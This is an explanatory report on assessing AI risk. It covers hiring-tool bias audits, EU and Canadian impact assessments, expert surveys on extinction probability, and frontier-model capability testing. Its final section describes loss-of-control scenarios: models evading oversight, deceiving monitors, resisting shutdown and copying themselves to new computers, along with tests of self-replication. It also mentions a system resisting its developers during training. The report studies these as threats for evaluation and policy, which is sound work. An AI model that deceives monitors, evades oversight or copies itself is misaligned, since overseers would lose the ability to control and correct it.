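Higher levels bring stricter duties. Systems at Level II or above must undergo peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), used an earlier version of the questionnaire to give one of its systems 52 risk points, which put it at Level II. A tool that helps officers prioritise active benefit claims got 30 points in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. That put it at Level I, with no duty to arrange a peer review or give notice of its use.

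Scores make systems easy to compare, and departments must publish them. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* finds that similar tools elsewhere also rely on self-assessment. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit. For the risk questions, however, it creates an incentive not to investigate, because a department that has never examined its data can end up at a lower level than one that looked and found problems.

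### Controls and the remaining risk

Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with risks. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, the maker of a hiring tool might stop the software from penalising career breaks, have recruiters check a sample of rejections, and warn employers not to use it for jobs it has not been tested on.

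Providers must test the system before release, against measures and thresholds they have fixed in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no numerical limit, and the provider makes the judgement. Two companies could get the same result on the same test and disagree about whether to release the product, since testing cannot determine how much risk other people should have to bear. Some of this freedom is unavoidable, because an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be intolerable in cancer screening.

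A company can also respond to a risk without reducing it. Sætra and Danaher list four standard responses: tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. They say transfer is a nice option for corporations but not for society. For example, an employer can make its software supplier pay for discrimination claims, but this doesn't get the rejected applicants an interview.

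Providers must keep collecting data after release and use it to update their analysis, and deployers must update a rights assessment when it is out of date. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A hiring tool may need to be reassessed when an employer starts recruiting for different jobs, even if the software hasn't changed.

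### The four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a screening tool, which selects 300 of the men and 210 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 21 per cent. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to select 240 women, 30 more than it did. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large among so many applicants would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. With only 100 men and 100 women, the same ratio would be much weaker evidence of unequal treatment, because a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in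 seven.

The employer now has good reason to investigate, and probably to stop using the tool until it has an explanation. But the ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many US workplace civil rights laws, as calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can still argue that its selection criteria are job-related and necessary for the business.

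The ratio also does not identify the cause of the disparity. The tool may have learned from past decisions that favoured men, in which case the employer should retrain or drop it. Or a smaller share of the women who applied may have had a qualification the job requires, and the employer should perhaps advertise more widely. The assessor should also compare the tool with the method it replaced. If recruiters reading CVs by hand had produced a ratio of 0.60, the tool's marginal risk of sex discrimination would be negative, although its own ratio would still be too low.

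A ratio above 0.80 does not guarantee fairness either. If the tool had selected 250 women, the ratio would be 0.83. But if another 200 applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 250 out of 1,200, or 21 per cent, and the true ratio would be about 0.69. The calculation also does not cover age, disability or what happens at the interview.

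### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audits must report these impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.70.

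*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reported how employers had responded five months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law applies to a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the decision, for instance if its score counts for more than any other criterion, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer with no report might have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or have ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders cannot tell which is true. The EU also lets providers judge whether their system is exempt, but they must register the system and document their reasons, which gives regulators a record to start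 from.

Wright and colleagues collected 13 audit reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent of them were above 0.80, according to Gerchick and colleagues. These reports may not be representative, because employers with bad results had a reason to keep them private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that an audit showing bias could attract lawsuits, so lawyers might advise a client that breaking the city's law was the smaller risk. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and damages in a discrimination case can be much larger.

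Gerchick and colleagues then searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had made public by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Many reports lacked data on some applicants' sex or race, and accounting for those applicants could often put a tool's impact ratio below 0.80. Some of the required measures also did not match how employers use the tools. For tools that score applicants, the audit gives the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth needs the share of each group that scored in the top tenth.

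Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave them to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report problems with data reliability and with which groups the audits include. They built software for these audits, so they have firsthand experience of the difficulties but also a product to promote.

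The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had relied largely on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain if they do not know that software rejected them.

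This evidence counts more against the design of Local Law 144 than against testing for bias. In the United Kingdom, the ICO's auditors could examine the companies' own records and tools, and they found faults that a published ratio would not have shown. Still, Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the New York law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to detect.

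### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A government can do much more damage than an employer, because people cannot take a benefit claim elsewhere. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its officials should check. In 2020 the country's data protection regulator found that the model had used applicants' nationality, Dutch or not Dutch, as an indicator of risk. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-risk claims received no explanation of the scores.

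In the wider scandal, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A competent assessment would probably have caught the use of nationality before launch, since listing the model's inputs and the groups it affected would have revealed it. It should also have rated the severity as high, because a family that has to repay years of benefits can lose its home. But the software was only part of the cause. Officials had long applied an all-or-nothing rule under which a small error could cost a family its entire benefit for the year, and an assessment of the model alone would have left that rule in place. The questions in Article 27 cover more of the problem because they include the deployer's own procedures, human oversight and complaints.

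### What a single assessment can miss

Sætra and Danaher use public infrastructure to show the merits and limits of judging AI by its area of use. Software that controls a water supply needs extra care because of where it is used, and the AI Act reflects this. But they also describe a society that gradually loses control of its water and electricity as it comes to depend on AI, and they conclude that looking at where AI is deployed is not enough to understand all of its risks.

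General-purpose models are harder to assess because they have no single purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. Forbidding hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the system.

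If the provider clearly excludes hiring and an employer uses the system for it anyway, the employer can take on the provider's duties. This settles who is responsible, though the guidelines are not binding. But the assessment is no easier, because the employer may have no way to inspect the underlying model.

Assessing products separately can also miss a fault they share. Suppose ten employers use different hiring tools, each of which wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tools reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If the tools are all built on the same model and the errors come entirely from that model, the chance is one in ten. Each employer would report the same error rate in both cases, so those reports would not reveal that a tenth of qualified applicants were being rejected by all ten employers.

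Defenders of use-case assessment can reply that the remedy is to assess the supplier, since one repair then reaches every customer. The AI Act partly does this by placing its main duties on providers. Local Law 144 places its duties only on employers, although most lease their tools from vendors. Even under the EU's approach, someone has to notice that several providers have built on the same faulty model.

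Some harm happens before anyone uses the product. Sætra and Danaher mention the environmental impact of training AI in large data centres, and one company in the ICO's audits had gathered people's profiles from job sites to build its database. Defenders of use-by-use assessment can fairly reply that environmental and data protection law already apply during development, and that Canadian departments have to start their assessment at the design stage. Those rules help less with the failure that worries Carlsmith. A system that resisted its developers during training could be dangerous before it had any customers, and an assessment of its intended use might never consider that behaviour.

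Small harms can also add up across many uses, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. Under Article 9, the overall remaining risk is judged one system at a time, so a hundred acceptable systems could together leave the same group of people with fewer jobs, loans and homes. The Act lets the Commission look more widely, because it must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones. That helps when a whole category of use turns out to be harmful, but less when the damage comes from the combined effect of categories that each do a little harm.

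Article 9 also excludes any risk that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The maker of a hiring tool can correct a biased ranking, but can do little about unemployment across the economy or a general loss of trust in institutions. The exclusion is sensible in that a legal duty to fix something beyond a company's control would achieve little. But it also allows a provider to follow every step correctly without considering the harms that Kasirzadeh fears.

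## How each side estimates likelihood and harm

An employer can measure how often a hiring tool makes a particular mistake. If it tests the tool on 1,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters consider qualified, and the tool rejects 40 of them, the rate of wrongful rejection is about 4 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 1.2 percentage points. Testing four times as many applicants would halve that margin. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can find its probability by counting cases, and the published figures come from asking people for their estimates.

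### What counting can and cannot do

Counts can also mislead, for example when an audit misses a tool that nobody has declared. In October 2024 Julie Menin, then an ordinary member of the New York City Council, argued for new rules on city agencies and cited a state audit that had found gaps in how agencies governed AI. She also mentioned an AI tool that the Department of Education had not reported, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926* (2024). An error rate for the city's software cannot include an unreported tool, but officials can fix that by finding the tool and testing it.

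Estimating harm from new uses also requires some judgement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that distinguishes actual harm from a credible risk of harm. In June 2026 most members of the New York City Council asked the city to pause generative AI in its schools. The OECD's *NYC Council Calls for Pause on AI Use in Public Schools* (2026) notes that nobody had reported direct harm to pupils but finds a credible risk of it. A few years of school records could show whether that finding was right.

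Laplace's law of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If each century humanity has survived is a trial, 100 centuries give a 1/102 chance of extinction in the next, or just under 1 per cent. Counting 2,000 centuries lowers it to 0.05 per cent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives "at most around 1%" for this kind of calculation but calls it naive, since people could now cause their own extinction in several ways. If only centuries with advanced AI count as trials, n is zero and the formula gives 50 per cent.

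Estimating likelihood from a frequency requires choosing a *reference class*, the group of similar cases from which the frequency is taken. This is difficult for advanced AI because it has no obvious reference class, whereas qualified applicants are an obvious one for a hiring tool.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts asked each participant one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause this, the second was how likely they were to cause it within 100 years, and the third was how likely human inability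 to control advanced AI was to cause it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the question set no time limit, 1,321 researchers gave a median, or middle answer, of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of participants gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording.

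AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median on the same question doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

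AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. It warns that the sample probably has too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less in those conferences and journals. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

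Another result raises doubts about how firm the answers are. Participants gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts says it does not fully understand it. If a change of wording can move a date by half a century, it could probably also change estimates of the probability of extinction.

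Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is. A robust method can establish what researchers believe, but van Erven was questioning the basis for those beliefs.

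The choice of respondents matters at least as much. People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers in the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported the answers of 241 AI models to the AI Impacts question. The answers clustered around 10 per cent, probably because the models' training data included published polls, so they do not independently confirm the researchers' estimate.

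Individual insiders have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three estimates would be meaningless because they differ in time frame and conditions.

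### The 3 per cent who named extinction

In April 2026 *Nature* published a feature by Elizabeth Gibney, "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), the feature reported that only 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The figure comes from a survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London.

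In June and July 2024, researchers invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, and the final sample is about 4 per cent of those invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Participants answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 replies into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Bias accounted for 4.5 per cent.

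The team separately counted the 4 per cent of researchers who worried about "alignment and control". Some of them may have meant a loss of human control, so the share worried about something like Carlsmith's argument could be as high as 7 per cent, which is still a small minority.

This result is consistent with the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent, because a researcher can think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts participants ranked their concerns in much the same order. When asked about the next 30 years, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

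O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a fair criticism of the headlines. But the question O'Donovan's team asked let respondents name only one main worry, so it cannot show how many take extinction seriously as a second or third. The London survey is useful to a legislator who wants to know what most troubles researchers, but it is a poor guide to how likely they think the worst outcome is.

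### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Researchers who build AI have no particular training in forecasting. So in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, brought specialists in AI and other dangers together with *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another.

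The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, the figure quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Neither group is obviously more likely to be right. The experts knew more about AI, but some may have entered the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters had built their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, which is limited evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

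Despite the gap, superforecasters also think AI is likely to cause serious harm. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, according to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. For a disaster of this size, forecasters can at least draw on past industrial accidents, cyberattacks and market crashes.

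*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants rated each risk anonymously, saw how others had reasoned and revised their answers over three rounds. IDM reports that they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The 24 ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and cyberattacks. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expert who expects one very expensive software failure and an expert who expects a pandemic could therefore give the same answer. The results support concern about catastrophic risk, but they are not estimates of the likelihood of extinction.

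### The expected-harm sum

Many people take small probabilities of extinction seriously because the *expected harm* is large. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction gives 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths. A 5 per cent chance gives 400 million.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
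|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Illustration | 8 million |
| 0.4% | Median superforecaster, by 2100 | 32 million |
| 3% | Median AI expert in the tournament, by 2100 | 240 million |
| 5% | Illustration | 400 million |
| More than 10% | Hubinger, within a decade | More than 800 million |

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated the likelihood of extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, and people could survive disempowerment. The survey's medians therefore do not belong in this table, although writers often use them this way.

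A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by a world population of about 8 billion, gives 8 million expected deaths. This is an average and not a forecast, since there are 999 chances in 1,000 that nobody dies from this cause and one that everybody does. The calculation is persuasive because governments already reason this way about floods and unsafe roads, and because even a sceptic's probability gives an enormous result. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected 4 per cent of qualified applicants would turn away about 40,000 in every million. That harm is serious and close to certain, but most people would consider it much smaller than 8 million deaths.

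Counting future people makes the difference even larger. *ARCHES* notes that official risk assessments rarely give any value to future generations. Bostrom used a figure of 10 million billion possible future lives, which would make cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point worth 100 million lives.

One objection is that the inputs vary widely. The figures in the table differ by a factor of 100, and so do the expected deaths. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that a single average can mislead when people multiply several uncertain probabilities, as Carlsmith did. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent.

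Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. The average is 5.05 per cent, although there is an even chance that the true risk is about 50 times smaller than that. Bates is right that the average describes neither possibility well. But it is still the correct figure for calculating expected harm, because people would die in the dangerous case whether or not it was typical. His argument is a reason to publish the whole range, but it does not make the risk negligible.

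The missing reference class is a deeper problem. An insurer that overestimates car accidents will notice when the claims come in. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, applies a similar standard to forecasts of extinction when she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline but would be almost impossible to check. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance within ten years still expects humanity to survive, so survival would do little to show that the estimate was wrong.

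Other critics object that tiny probabilities can dominate every decision. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone can invent a scenario with that probability. A government that always acted on such calculations would have to spend heavily on each newly imagined disaster. The usual reply is that even superforecasters put the risk from AI thousands of times higher than one in a million, but this persuades only people who trust the forecasts.

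### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not trust estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil), they write that governments have to choose which dangers to address and do not worry much about an alien invasion, for example. They argue that forecasters who want a government to restrict AI should therefore be able to justify their probability estimates.

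Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The first is to use the frequency of past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to the arrival of superintelligent AI. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion and the number of asteroids. There is no such theory of how AI developers, governments and future machines will behave. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expressing it as a percentage makes speculation look like measurement.

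In their view, a good record on other questions does not solve this, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare events. Two forecasters might assess the same 100 unlikely disasters, with one giving each disaster a 1 per cent chance and the other giving 0.1 per cent. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster looks slightly better. But there was a 37 per cent chance of that result even if the first was right, so 100 forecasts give only weak evidence about which forecaster is right, despite the tenfold difference between their estimates.

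Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates of existential risk and do more good than harm even if that risk is negligible. They consider restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make it worse. He did not think this proved that governments should restrict AI, only that leaving it unrestricted was not a neutral default. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has a policy, and that policy suits some levels of risk better than others.

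A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, suggests starting with the decision and asking only whether the probability is high enough to change it. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and the government values each life at $1 million. Losing 8 billion lives would cost $8,000 trillion, so the rule would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.00125 per cent, or one in 80,000. The superforecasters' estimate is about 300 times that. A government that accepted these assumptions could adopt the rule without settling whether the risk was 0.4 per cent or 10 per cent.

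But the calculation assumes the rule works. If the rule were as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, for instance because it might push research towards less careful developers, its expected benefit would be zero at every probability of extinction. The dispute would then be about the rule's effects, which are also uncertain but easier to study.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend doing nothing. They prefer measures that would be useful even if the danger is not real, which is sensible when the estimates are so poor. But this preference also rules out measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is real, such as a long pause in development. Englander's reply is stronger against this part of the essay, because a government that rejects such measures has to assume that the risk is low or that the measures would not reduce it.

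### The New York City Council hearing

The New York City Council asked AI companies for a number at a hearing on 5 October 2026, chaired by Menin, by then the Council's Speaker. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend, despite a subpoena.

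KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin asked each witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of those was remotely acceptable. She added that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Alice Friend of Google said that no rigorous method yet existed for estimating the risk reliably, according to World Journal's *4大AI巨頭代表視訊出席公聽會 拒為災難風險定概率*. Logan Graham of Anthropic and Shane Cahill of Meta gave no figure either, and Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk.

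Friend's answer is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position and is probably accurate. Dwyer's reasoning also makes sense up to a point, since the exact figure doesn't matter if every plausible one is too high. But she did not say what risk would be low enough, so a legislator cannot tell when a company's case for control is strong enough. The others' silence is weak evidence about the danger, because companies have legal and commercial reasons not to name a number under oath whether they think the risk is tiny or large.

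Menin also asked the witnesses to raise a hand if their company had insurance against such a catastrophe, and nobody did. She then asked whether the public would end up paying.

CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the Council was considering ten measures. The one that attracted most attention would ban companies from selling or deploying an AI model in the city unless an independent party had verified it and people could shut it down in an emergency, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. This ban does not depend on an estimate of how likely harm is. The two bills that members had formally introduced deal with particular uses of AI. According to World Journal, one would require disclosure of how algorithms affect city jobs, and the other would restrict fake images of elected officials and candidates.

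## How frontier models are tested for catastrophic scenarios

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not give the New York City Council a probability of catastrophe, but all three test new models for abilities that a catastrophe would require. Testers divide the broad claim that AI could do enormous harm into scenarios, usually a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a loss of control. They list the steps each scenario needs, check whether a model can carry them out or help a person do so, and compare the results with a capability threshold. As with a hiring tool, testers can examine a real system, but the harm they are testing for has not happened and may never happen.

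At a summit in England in 2023, world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of such risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They find the evidence uneven. It is solid for AI's ability to find flaws in software, for example, but the evidence for dangers that depend on future abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

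| Scenario | Steps it requires | What testers can measure | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Plan, obtain materials, produce the agent, release it | Whether a model helps people with similar but harmless laboratory work | Intent, access to materials, how far a disease would spread |
| Cyberattack | Choose a target, find a flaw, exploit it, stay inside, steal or destroy | Whether a model finds and exploits flaws in software | How defenders respond, whether the damage lasts |
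| Loss of control | Evade oversight, follow long plans, resist attempts to stop it | Whether a model deceives monitors or copies itself in a simulation | Whether it would do so in real use |

Listing the steps matters because a scenario fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose a plot has five steps and an untrained person has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A model that makes one step certain doubles that to 6 per cent, while one that raises every step to 80 per cent brings it to 33 per cent. Moderate help with every step can therefore be more dangerous than a great deal of help with one, and a test of a single skill would miss that danger.

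Developers say in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a "High" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI adds safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can develop working remote attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

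A company can also add safeguards without showing that its model has reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did this in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 although its tests had found no definitive evidence of the dangerous ability. The precaution was reasonable, but it is weak evidence that the model could help anyone build a weapon.

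### Marginal risk

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. That score does not measure the model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds, because novices can find much of the same information online and may fail through clumsiness even with good advice. Measuring marginal risk requires an *uplift study*, which compares people who use the model with people who work without it.

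Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 determined novices could produce a dangerous virus using only the internet, and 14 could with a model's help. The model's marginal contribution would be 4 in 1,000. If only 10 succeeded with the model's help, it would add nothing for novices, even if it scored well on virology exams.

A developer can also miss a growing danger if it compares each new model only with the previous one. If novices succeed 20 per cent more often with each new model, then after five models they would succeed about two and a half times as often as at the start (1.2⁵ = 2.49), although no single release had looked alarming. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing novices' results with each model to their results using only the internet.

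### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to make that comparison. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

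Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus, all without being told how. These tasks made up the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was a harmless substitute, because research on real weapons could break national security laws or international treaties. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

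Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent), so there is no sign that AI helped anyone finish. Measuring marginal risk changed the finding here. Without the internet-only group, the researchers would have seen four novices complete the work with AI and might have credited the AI.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

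The trial was too small to show whether AI gave a modest benefit or none. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The work was difficult partly because it depends on laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. A trained biologist might notice mistakes that novices may miss, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI would help an expert. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. They supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks,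 so even the participants who finished had not shown that they could run such a project alone.

Other studies have had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, and earlier ones that found little or no effect. So the Cambridge trial is decent evidence against the claim that chatbots of mid-2025 had made virus production easy for anyone. It has much less bearing on extinction, because even if every novice had succeeded, an attacker would still need a pathogen that spread across the world and overcame every attempt to contain it.

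### Hacking tests and the "Critical" rating

Tests of hacking ability can use real software, so they resemble the actual danger more closely than harmless laboratory work does. The results up to late 2025 were mixed. In a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real programs. According to Bengio and colleagues, another system placed in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. They also cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, examined whether two models could copy themselves to new computers. The models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other steps.

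In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion, while people made the main decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that models' hacking ability rose quickly in 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for hacking ability in February. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High". On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level.

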